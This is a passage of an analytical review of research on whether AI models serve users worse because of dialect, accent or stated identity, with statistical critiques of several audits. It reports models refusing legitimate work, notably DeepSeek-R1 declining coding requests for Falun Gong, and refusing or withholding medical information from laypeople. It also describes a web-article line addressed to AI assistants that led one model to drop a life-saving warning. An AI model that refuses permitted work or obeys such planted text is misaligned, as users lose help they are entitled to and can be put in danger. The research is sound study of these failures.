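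The descriptions clearly affected Gemini's responses, about two-thirds of which included greetings such as "Olá" and "Namaste". But the difference in accuracy was small. Gemini solved 67.58% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 66.04% on average with a described user. Only the result for the Indian non-binary junior developer, 63.98%, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For that user, Gemini solved 78 problems only with the neutral prompt and 40 only with the description. If the description made no difference, those 118 problems should split about evenly, with a standard deviation of 5.4 around 59, so 78 is 3.5 standard deviations too high. Gemini scored lower for all 18 described users than with the neutral prompt, but all 18 were compared with the same neutral run, so a chance high score in that run could explain why they all fell below it.

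GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern, solving 36.68% of the problems with the neutral prompt and 41.20% on average with a described user. All 18 differences were significant, but most of this apparent benefit seems to come from a limit on output length. GPT-OSS failed to finish 275 problems with the neutral prompt but only about 203 with each described user, and the published percentages fit only if unfinished answers count as failures. Among the problems it finished, its success rate was 49.6% with the neutral prompt and about 51.0% with a described user, which reduces the gap from 4.5 points to 1.4. It is unclear why the neutral prompt led to more unfinished answers, but the example shows that a performance factor can produce 18 significant differences.

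Medical questions give stronger evidence of withholding. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) found that the same model would give a doctor a schedule for gradually reducing a drug but refuse to give that schedule to a patient. When caution conflicted with what the person needed, models included the required actions 13.1 percentage points less often for laypeople than for doctors. The answers to doctors show that the models had the knowledge. However, some developers may want a model to give doctors more freedom, so this gap is less clearly unfair than one between two patients.

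In the most recent test, from November 2026, *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gave five models 100 everyday questions about health, money, law and safety, and changed only what the assistant "remembered" about the user. In one condition, the memory described someone who gets anxious about detailed information and is not good with numbers. The user hadn't asked for shorter answers. Compared with a memory containing three irrelevant lines, this one raised the share of answers that missed a critical fact by 10 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 12 in DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7 in Claude Haiku 5.5. The rises in GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero.

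The irrelevant lines, used as a control, raised Gemini's rate from 16% to 28% on their own, so over half of its total rise, to 38%, came from having more text in memory. DeepSeek's case is clearer because the irrelevant lines had no such effect. When the memory mentioned anxiety, 61% to 78% of DeepSeek's reasoning texts contained a decision to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% when it did not. DeepSeek therefore probably had the information it left out. But this memory was about a person's feelings, and the result does not show that DeepSeek would treat a nationality or a job in the same way.

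*The Personalization Trap* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of social status. It reports that stored user profiles significantly changed scores on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse. Several of the stronger models also performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users facing economic or social barriers.

All of these tests describe the user to the model. Using the person's own writing as the cue also changes the text the model has to work with. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at varying levels of fluency and gave the resulting 190,911 versions to 34 open-weight models. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetoric but did not copy misspellings. The worse responses could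 come from a habit of matching the user's style or from a real difficulty in working from weaker instructions. A separate comparison is needed to test whether describing a user leads to the same gap as changing how the user writes.

### When is a simpler answer suitable help?

A model that explains things differently to different people may be doing its job. Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, an audit of explanations in science and mathematics, shows how hard it can be to tell this from unequal service. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students. The models had to explain problems to each student, and the researchers measured the reading level of the explanations by averaging three formulas. One of these, the Flesch–Kincaid formula, is

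grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

All four models gave simpler explanations to students with low incomes. GPT-4o-mini wrote at grade level 11.30 for Americans with high incomes and 10.65 for those with low incomes. It wrote at 11.57 for Americans without a disability and 10.70 for those with one. GPT-OSS-20B, however, gave simpler explanations to Indian students without a disability than to those with one. After correction for multiple comparisons, caste and race had no general effect. When several characteristics were combined, the gap between the most and least privileged students reached 2.55 grade levels.

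Most of the single differences are modest. By the formula above, 0.65 of a grade equals fewer than two extra words per sentence. The researchers also told the models to tailor each explanation to the student, but the profiles gave no information about what the student knew, so the models could use only details such as income, disability and college. The results show which assumptions the models make when they have to guess a student's level. They are much weaker evidence that a model would simplify an answer without being told to adapt it.

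Reading level is also a poor measure of quality. In a published example, Qwen 2.5-32B explained an electrical circuit at grade level 18.66 to a privileged Indian student and at 8.42 to a disadvantaged one. The simpler version defines a capacitor and a phase angle, which many students would welcome. Both versions make the same mistake. They subtract the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to find the voltage across the capacitor, which is wrong for alternating current (the answer is about 173 volts). However, the basic definitions took up so much of the 512-token limit that the disadvantaged student's explanation was cut off before the later steps.

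Simpler wording seems suitable when there is good reason to think the user wants or needs it and the answer still contains what matters. Low income is not a good reason, since it is a poor guide to how much physics a student at an elite college understands. Neither is a bare mention of disability. Schooling in Hindi is a harder case because such a student might find plain English easier, but asking would be better than assuming.

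Cahyono provides evidence on the second condition. In one scenario, someone with an attached garage asks where to put a petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. With no stored preference, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 333 words, starting with a warning never to run it indoors or in the garage. When its memory included a preference for short, simple answers, it wrote 23 words and still said to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. When a line addressed to AI assistants in a web article had led the model to record that the user wanted no warnings, it answered only "Under an eave or awning," which could lead to fatal carbon monoxide poisoning.

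So short answers can keep essential facts, but they often don't. Across the five models, memories about the user raised the share of answers with a missing critical fact by 14 points, but by only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of the same length, so most of the harm came from brevity itself. Having the model list the essential points before looking at the user's profile helped more than telling it not to omit them. Listing them first cut DeepSeek's rate of missing facts from 47% to 19% in the condition with the most pressure to simplify. A suitable answer for the trader, no longer than the vague reply he got, would be "Better not: with lisinopril, ibuprofen can harm your kidneys. Paracetamol is usually safer."

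### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

The American security company CrowdStrike applied a similar test to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each given with 121 versions of the instructions. Of these versions, 108 combine one of 12 settings, such as a bank or a hospital, with one of nine places or groups, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs (both lists include "none"). The other 13 name organisations. CrowdStrike ran each version of each task five times, making 30,250 requests. These details indicate who the code is for, which may not be the person asking for it.

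R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Each version had 250 runs, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 33%. If the 19% also comes from 250 runs, the interval for the difference is about 1 to 16 points, and p is about 0.03.

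That calculation treats the runs as independent, but five attempts at the same task are likely to have similar results. If the correlation between attempts is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the interval around 27.2% would widen to about 18% to 37%. Comparing each task with its own baseline would recover some of the lost precision.

The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. If none of the 120 other versions differed from the plain one, about six would still reach p < 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, would require p < 0.0004, and the Tibet result falls far short of that. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result, since it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike does say that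 mentions of Tibet, Falun Gong or Uyghurs led to significantly less secure code. Publishing the combined rates would make this easy to check, because Tibet appeared in 3,000 requests across the 12 settings, enough to bring the standard error below 1 percentage point.

The comparison also changes both the type of system and the mention of Tibet. Code for an industrial control system may be riskier wherever the system is, so the proper baseline mentions the control system but not Tibet. CrowdStrike's list of versions implies that it tested this one. The rate for that version is probably the 22.8% that Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* both take from a Washington Post report. If so, mentioning Tibet added 4.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −3 to 12, so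 the published figures for this example are compatible with Tibet having no effect.

The Islamic State case is much better evidence that a description can affect the security of the code, though few people would want the model to help the militant group. According to Slashdot, the rate of insecure code for control systems rose by 19 points, to 42.1%, when the group was to run them. R1 refused 61% of requests for the group, so perhaps only 98 of the 250 runs produced code, but the interval for the increase is still about 8 to 30 points.

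R1's refusals are the study's best evidence of a learned disposition. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always wrote the code. A lack of skill is a very poor explanation, because R1 often produced a detailed plan during its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike had downloaded the model and run it without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model's training.

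The cause of the less secure code is less certain. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that political training taught the model negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then affected its code. Slashdot also reports the theory that projects from regions like Tibet were of lower quality in the training data. If R1 could write the same program securely without the word "Tibet" in the request, this would be a learned disposition, even though it sounds like a competence gap. The added detail may also simply distract the model, and requests that mention customers in Iceland or a film crew would help to test this.

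## Is a dialect or accent misunderstood, or judged?

A dialect or an accent, unlike a line about a stall in Warri, also changes the words or sounds the model has to interpret. If the trader's Pidgin gets a worse answer than the accountant's English, the model may have misread him or judged him for the way he writes. Psychologists have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart when people distrust foreign accents.

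In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar (2010) tried to remove prejudice about the speaker from their experiment. Listeners heard trivia statements, such as a claim that giraffes can go without water for longer than camels, and rated how likely each was to be true. They knew that the speakers were only reading sentences the experimenters had given them, so a speaker's knowledge or honesty was irrelevant. They still gave lower ratings to statements in a foreign accent. Lev-Ari and Keysar argue that accented speech takes more effort to process and that listeners mistake this effort for doubt. In a second experiment, listeners who were told about this corrected for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

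Later results are mixed. Souza and Markman (2013) did not find the effect in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*. Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) did, and also found that hearing the accent beforehand made listeners more trusting. This fits the effort account, since practice makes an accent easier to follow. An experiment described in Harvard Business Review (2026) links accented speech to more mental effort and to lower ratings of warmth and trustworthiness. But in *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 137 adults rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because the speakers seemed warmer. The ratings were better predicted by how standard the accent was than by fluency or stereotypes. The effort account is plausible, but even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the setting.

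### One message in two guises

Researchers usually measure attitudes to a way of speaking with the matched-guise technique, which Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in Montreal in 1960. Bilingual speakers read the same passage in English and in French, and listeners, who thought they were hearing different people, rated each voice for traits such as intelligence. Differences between speakers cannot explain the differences in ratings, because every speaker was heard in both languages.

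Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models texts with the same meaning in African American English and Standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writer. The adjectives were more negative for African American English, although newer models described African Americans favourably when the prompt named them. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed stronger covert stereotypes, whereas the stereotypes should have weakened if misunderstanding were the main cause.

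*Large language models discriminate against speakers of German dialects* (Bui et al., 2025) found a similar pattern. Models linked dialect speakers with traits such as being uneducated or careless, and these associations also affected simulated hiring decisions. *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers* (Burke, 2025) reports that the stereotypes appeared in nearly all of the tests. The associations were stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it gave examples of it. This result is the most useful for separating the two explanations, because a standard German sentence saying that someone speaks a dialect leaves little to misunderstand.

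The models in Hofmann's study were more favourable when a race was named, but those in Bui's study were less favourable when a dialect was named. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about race but not about regional speech, though neither experiment tests this.

The most recent matched-guise study includes the trader's own language. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Earlier comparisons of two American varieties could not separate the effect of race from that of prestige. Including Nigerian Standard English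 helps because it suggests a Black writer but lacks Pidgin's low status.

Orji says that any difference must come from the dialect, since the four versions mean the same thing. That is right, but a dialect can cause a difference either because it is hard to read or because it carries a stigma. Nigerian Standard English also helps to separate these two causes, because a model that handles American English should have little trouble reading it.

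### When the model knows the words

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, checked comprehension directly. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch among young people in cities, with many words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. *Doekoe*, for example, means money. Seven models received 75 Straattaal words mixed with their standard Dutch equivalents, and assigned each word to one of two names, such as Ayoub or Dennis. The score for stereotyping was

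bias = (stereotypical pairs − opposite pairs) / all pairs

which runs from −1 to 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, meaning that about 93% of its pairs followed the stereotype. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Qwen3-30B only 0.05.

In an earlier test of 228 Straattaal words, GPT-5.1 defined 36% correctly and GPT-5-mini 25%. The other five models defined at most 20%, or about 46 words, so for each of them the main test must have included nearly 30 words that it could not define. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each model with only the Straattaal words it had defined correctly. The bias fell by 0.08 from an average of 0.55 across the seven models, so unfamiliar words seem to account for about a seventh of the association. A model that cannot define *doekoe* may still assign it to Ayoub because the word looks foreign.

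This is good evidence that the association does not depend on misunderstanding, but weaker evidence of prejudice, since knowing who tends to use a word is part of knowing the language. Dutch people scored 0.84 on a shorter version of the same task. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that the larger models' stronger associations may partly reflect greater familiarity with Straattaal.

Ratings of the language itself come closer to measuring contempt. On a 100-point scale from negative to positive, Dutch participants rated Straattaal 44 points below standard Dutch. The models' average gap was only about 10 points, but a third of their prompts instructed them to answer as Straattaal speakers, which made the ratings much more favourable. The published differences between conditions imply a gap of about 25 points without that instruction, still smaller than the gap among people. Neither task involved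 helping anyone, so the results do not show whether a Straattaal speaker would get worse advice.

### What did the model hear?

With speech, the model can go wrong before it reaches the meaning. Engineers measure this with the word error rate, which is

WER = (substituted + missing + added words) / words spoken

Schlosser (2026), in *Accent bias*, reports on a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which all the speakers read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British ones. Because the script was identical, the gap can't come from differences in what people said, but it could come from errors in recognising their speech. If a model misrecognises part of a Nigerian candidate's answer, it may mark her down for something she never said. To call the gap a judgement of the accent, we would need the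 models' error rates for the same recordings, and preferably a comparison limited to recordings they transcribed correctly.

Mishearing is a realistic possibility. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* found that the transcription accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while human raters showed no such bias. Mishearing can also lead to judgement. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered people's ratings of both the speaker and the content. A company that transcribes job interviews and passes only the text to a second model could therefore still penalise an accent.

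A model can have a high error rate on an accent that it is able to recognise. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognition for financial voice assistants. When Qwen3-ASR-1.7B processed audio in chunks, it got 22.2% of words wrong in Scottish speech, compared with about 13% for the other British accents. When it processed whole recordings, its error rate for Scottish speech was 11.4%, in line with the rest. The model could evidently handle the accent, and chunking was a performance factor that happened to hurt Scottish speakers most.

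*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) measured both transcription accuracy and the quality of help. Three speech models answered the same requests spoken in six accents. Two of the models transcribed all six about equally well, with error rates of 5.8% to 9.1%, so mishearing is unlikely to explain the differences in their answers. When another model compared answers in pairs, those given to Eastern European speakers won 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. Most comparisons of respectfulness (88%) were ties, so the answers differed mainly in helpfulness rather than politeness.

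The size of the gap depends on the method, though. When the judging model picked the best and worst answers from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The speech models also rarely identified the accents correctly. This is evidence against the idea that a model recognises a speaker's nationality and then gives less help, but a learned disposition does not require the model to name the group.

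Accent may affect accuracy on questions with right answers less than it affects open-ended help. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nearly equal accuracy on spoken questions in American and Indian accents. Kim, Yoo and colleagues, in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, ruled out mishearing as an explanation for differences by pairing the same recordings of native speakers with different faces and asking models to judge language proficiency. Since the sound never changes, any reliable difference in the judgments must come from the face. This design can detect bias about who is speaking, but not a reaction to the accent itself.

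### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, respond to dialect and to stated identity. The models had to respond in one sentence to the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave the instruction in African American English or Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English), and a control gave it in standard English. The Wikipedia text was always in standard English, which leaves much less room for misunderstanding than a whole question in dialect.

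Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it, and they call the drop in refusals a "dialect jailbreak". The counts support a narrower conclusion, because Qwen never refused and only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures to complete the task were outright refusals on policy grounds. Most of the others were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which is reasonable when the prompt is half a sentence from Wikipedia.

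Each version had about 2,200 prompts. Gemma gave these evasive replies 630 times (29%) to users who said they were Black, 116 times (5%) when the instruction was in African American English and 95 times (4%) in the standard English control. African American English therefore didn't reduce evasive replies compared with standard English. It did so only compared with the prompts that stated an identity, which also gave the user's sex and job. A control with the job but no race would show how much of that difference comes from having an introduction. With the Singlish instruction, the number fell to 16, but that instruction also asked more directly for "one short sentence answer", which may have made the task clearer.

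The comparison between stated identities is more convincing because only one word changes. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to answer someone who said he was Black than someone who said he was White. Inability probably doesn't explain this, because Gemma answered some versions of the prompt and not others for 706 of the sentence beginnings.

### Do different cues measure the same thing?

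In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether auditors can treat a name, a dialect and a stated race as interchangeable signs of the same group. They asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, salary and legal advice. For each request, they subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. They then compared cues to see whether they shifted the answers to the same requests in the same direction and by similar amounts.

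Psychologists expect such a measure to have convergent validity, meaning that different ways of measuring the same thing agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that measurements of different things differ. If the models were responding to race, a Black name and African American English should produce similar shifts, and Black and White names should produce different ones.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
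|---|---|
| Same race, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The lists had few names in common, so the agreement of 0.99 suggests that the result does not depend on which names a researcher picks. But results from names agree poorly with results from dialect, which is a failure of convergent validity. The last row shows a failure of discriminant validity, because changing the kind of cue altered the pattern of answers more than changing the race did.

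Tonneau and colleagues may overstate the agreement between name lists, however, because every shift subtracts the same answers without a cue. The models gave partly random answers. If the answer without a cue happened to be unusually low for some request, every cue would seem to raise it. Suppose that the cues had no effect at all, and that for every answer without a cue there were m answers with one cue and n with another. The two sets of shifts would still correlate at

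r = 1 / √[(1 + 1/m) × (1 + 1/n)]

Each list had 100 Black names, so with m = n = 100 this gives 0.99, the same as the published figure. The result for Black and White names would also be 0.99. Dialect had only one version of each request, so its correlation with names would be 0.70. The observed 0.49 is lower, which suggests that dialect has an effect of its own, but part of the contrast with 0.99 comes from having fewer versions. Using a separate set of answers without a cue for each comparison would remove the artefact.

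Correlations also don't show differences in averages. If a model told every Black user to ask for $5,000 less than the corresponding White user, the two groups' results would still be perfectly correlated. Average outcomes are therefore better evidence, but they too depended on the cue. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no gap between Black and White users, but dialect and stated identity often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users on the same requests.

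One reason may be that models recognise some cues to a user's race better than others. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess the user's race, it identified 99.4% of Black users who stated their race, 14.8% of those who wrote in African American English and 5% to 12% of those with typically Black names. The race it guessed predicted its advice better than the race the cue was meant to signal. An audit that uses only names may find no gap because the model rarely recognised the cue.

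The cues also differ in ways unrelated to race. Earlier conversations raised the reading level of the prompt by about five school grades, while African American English lowered it by 0.65 of a grade, and reading level affected the advice independently. Translation into dialect can also change the facts. One request about unexplained weight loss became "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". In African American English, "done" can mark something as completed, so a model that understood the dialect well might conclude that the weight loss had stopped and give less urgent advice.

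The evidence on accents is somewhat more reassuring. *VIBE* (2026) ranked speech models by how much their answers varied with the speaker's accent, and the rankings from two collections of recordings correlated at 0.76. This is agreement within one kind of cue, like the agreement between name lists, and it does not show that models would rank the same way for dialects as for accents.

### Controls for a dialect audit

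To find out why the trader gets worse answers, an auditor should first ask the model to translate his Pidgin questions into standard English, and have Pidgin speakers check the translations. The auditor should exclude any question the model misreads from the analysis for both users, because excluding it only for the trader would leave him with an easier set of questions than the accountant. A correct translation doesn't prove that the model understood the question when answering it, since the model may interpret Pidgin more accurately when explicitly asked to translate.

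The auditor can then feed the model's own translations back to it as new questions, without mentioning Pidgin. Suppose the model gives good answers to 90% of questions in the accountant's English, 60% in Pidgin and 84% in its own translations of the Pidgin. Errors that show up in translation then explain about 6 points of the 30-point gap. The auditor can also ask the questions in standard English with an added line saying that the user normally writes in Pidgin. If that lowers the share of good answers to 72%, and an equally long neutral line does not, 18 points are probably due to a disposition, since there was no Pidgin to misread. The last 6 points could come from either cause. The model may be worse at reasoning about a question in Pidgin than at translating it, or it may react more strongly to Pidgin than to a mention of it. The figures are only a guide, because these effects may not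 simply add together.

Comparison dialects can help explain what remains. If an equally difficult variety with higher status gets better answers than Pidgin, difficulty probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Difficulty should be measured by the model's translation errors, not by how hard the variety is for a human reader. Native speakers should write the questions, and others should confirm that the versions mean the same thing. The model should see one version at a time, as in ordinary use, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that showing the versions together strengthens the bias.

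Spoken audits need several real speakers for each accent, and transcripts from the same model in the same mode, whether chunked or whole. Synthetic voices are cheaper and allow exact control of the script, but ratings of their naturalness can be biased by accent. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners rated Japanese-accented English as less natural than American English, and even those told to judge only how human the speech sounded tended to mark down strong accents. An auditor who used such ratings to match voices for quality could remove part of the accent.

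## Is the model worse at telling cases apart, or using a different threshold?

A chatbot that answers questions about medicines should, for example, refuse to explain how to hide crushed tablets in someone's drink, but should answer a question about whether it is safe to crush a tablet for a child who can't swallow it. Suppose an audit finds that it refuses harmless requests from people like the trader almost twice as often as those from people like the accountant. The model may be worse at telling the trader's harmless requests from harmful ones. Or it may tell them apart just as well, but refuse him on less evidence of danger. Signal detection theory, which began with radar and was taken up by psychologists in the 1950s, offers a way to measure the difference.

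The theory assumes that every request gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful requests give more on average, but the two sets overlap, and the judge refuses whenever the evidence is above a threshold. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

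where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28). So d′ is the distance between the averages of the two sets, in standard deviations, and c is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them. A negative c means that the judge leans towards refusing. Here are invented results for three groups of users.

| Group | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
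|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 95.4% | 18.9% | 2.56 | −0.40 |
| C | 81.1% | 18.9% | 1.76 | 0 |

Groups B and C get needless refusals equally often, but for different reasons. The model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well for B as for A, but it refuses B's requests on weaker evidence of harm. With C, it favours neither refusing nor complying, but it confuses harmful and harmless requests more often. An audit that used only harmless requests would find a refusal rate of 18.9% for both groups and miss this difference.

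Research on people suggests that it isn't safe to read a lower d′ as a competence gap or a lower c as a learned disposition.

### Deciding whether to shoot

The best-known use of d′ and c to study bias is a video game experiment. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) showed 40 students, nearly all of them White, 80 pictures of men in places such as parks and train stations. Half of the men were Black and half White, and half held a gun while the others held a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. The students had 850 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They pressed "shoot" slightly faster for armed men who were Black (544 milliseconds, against 554 for White men), and "don't shoot" slightly faster for unarmed men who were White (623 milliseconds, against 634 for Black men).

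In a second experiment with a shorter time limit, the effect appeared in errors instead of speed. Out of 20 armed men of each race, participants failed to shoot an average of 2.46 White men and 1.48 Black men. Out of 20 unarmed men of each race, they shot an average of 2.40 White men and 3.29 Black men. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of 2.34 for White men and 2.42 for Black men, and a c of 0.01 for White men and −0.24 for Black men. Participants could tell guns from phones about equally well for both races, but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man.

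This threshold did not seem to depend on dislike. In a third experiment, the size of the bias varied with how participants described the cultural stereotype of Black people, but not with their own prejudice. In a fourth, Black and White participants showed similar bias. People can apparently pick up such a tendency from their culture without endorsing it, so it is a fairly close human parallel to a learned disposition.

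The game also shows that a threshold of zero is not always the right one. Players won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. The threshold that wins the most points is

best c = (1/d′) × ln(odds against a gun × cost of wrongly shooting / cost of wrongly sparing)

where ln is the natural logarithm and each cost is the difference in points between the right and wrong choice. Guns were as common as harmless objects, and the costs were 25 and 50, so the best c was about −0.29. The participants' threshold for Black men was therefore closer to the best one than their threshold for White men. They were still biased, because the points and the share of guns were the same for both races, and so the threshold should have been the same too.

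*Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a German version of the task, which tested 208 police officers and 237 civilians with pictures of Arab and White men. The average c was about zero for Arab men and above zero for White men, so participants were reluctant to see a weapon in a White man's hand rather than eager to see one in an Arab man's. The difference in c was small, about 0.07 for police and 0.06 for civilians. The wider evidence on police officers is mixed. Stelter and colleagues cite studies that found no bias and one that found the reverse.

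### A threshold, or different evidence?

Signal detection theory models a decision as a single comparison of evidence with a threshold, and ignores how long the decision takes. The drift-diffusion model includes time. Evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, "shoot" and "don't shoot", and moves unsteadily up or down as the person takes in more of the picture. The person responds when the evidence reaches a boundary. A player already inclined to shoot would start closer to "shoot". A player who saw the same gun as more threatening in a Black man's hand would start in the usual place, but the evidence would drift towards "shoot" faster. These two biases produce different combined patterns of response times and errors, so researchers can estimate both the starting point and the drift.

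*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) fitted this model to four sets of data from 318 White participants. The starting point leaned towards shooting, as the scoring encouraged, but no more for Black men than for White men. Race affected the drift. When a man was armed, evidence for shooting built up faster if he was Black, by 0.19 units (95% interval 0.01 to 0.39). For unarmed men, the combined difference was 0.13 and its interval included zero. Participants also set the boundaries slightly further apart for Black men, which makes decisions slower and more accurate. Pleskac and colleagues suggest that participants may have been trying to control their own prejudice.

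This undermines equating bias with a lower threshold. A signal detection analysis of the first dataset would have found no reliable effect of race on the threshold, c, although race clearly affected how fast people responded. Across all four datasets, the effect of race on c depended on the time limit, but its effect on the drift did not.

A test with blurred pictures gives an even stronger reason not to read c as caution. In the third dataset, blurring the object in a man's hand reduced wrongful shootings from 12% to 10% and increased missed guns from 9% to 13%. In the signal detection analysis, the change was mainly in c, which rose by 0.15. There was no reliable change in d′, even though blurring should lower it by making guns and phones harder to tell apart. The experimenters had changed only the picture, and the likely explanation is that a clearly visible phone looks a little like a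 gun, so blurring weakened the evidence of a gun in both kinds of picture. Because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two sets, it changes when both sets shift and the threshold stays where it was.

The same could happen to the trader. If the model only half understands Pidgin, and unfamiliar wording makes every request look slightly more dangerous, c will fall even though the model's threshold has not changed. That would be a competence gap. Mentioning a stall in Warri could lower c in the same way, by making every request look more dangerous, but that would be a learned disposition. The formulas cannot distinguish these explanations, though a matched-user test in English could.

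The diffusion model does not fully settle the question for people either. Pleskac and colleagues give two explanations of their result, and their data fit both. Participants may have treated race itself as evidence of threat, or they may have used a lower standard when deciding whether each moment's impression counted towards "shoot". The second explanation also involves a threshold, but at an earlier stage.

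### Base rates, caution and inattention

A threshold can also depend on how likely the judge thinks a harmful request is. These odds matter as much as the costs in the formula for the best c. Suppose group A's threshold of zero is the best one for A. Group B's threshold of −0.40 would then be the best one for B if the odds of a harmful request were 2.8 times as high in group B. A model might have learned such a difference from its training data, whether or not it is real.

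An accurate base rate would not turn this into a competence gap. The model could still judge B's requests by A's standard, and it has learned not to. Whether it should is a separate question. I would need a strong reason to accept it for medical questions, because

 most of its cost falls on people who asked nothing harmful.

Weaker ability can itself lead to a lower threshold. Suppose that missing a harmful request is twice as bad as refusing a harmless one, that the two kinds of request are equally common, and that the model always uses the best threshold. With a d′ of 2.56, the best c is −0.27, and the model will refuse 16% of harmless requests. With a d′ of 1.76, the best c is −0.39, and it will refuse 31%. A model that interprets Pidgin less accurately and lowers its threshold to compensate would therefore appear to have a stricter policy towards Pidgin speakers as well as a competence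 gap.

Inattention does the opposite and makes a disposition look like missing ability. Suppose a judge can distinguish requests as well as the model does for group A, but ignores the content of 22% of group C's requests and decides those by tossing a coin. The judge will refuse about 81% of C's harmful requests and 19% of the harmless ones, which are C's figures in the table. The d′ of 1.76 correctly describes how well the refusals separate the two kinds of request, but the judge could have separated them better by reading every request. Psychologists who think people neglect faces of other races have this kind of loss in mind.

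### Do language models fit the theory?

In a person, changing the rewards should move the threshold and leave sensitivity alone. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each token, does the same in a model. Three small models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and sensitivity was how well this average separated right answers from wrong ones.

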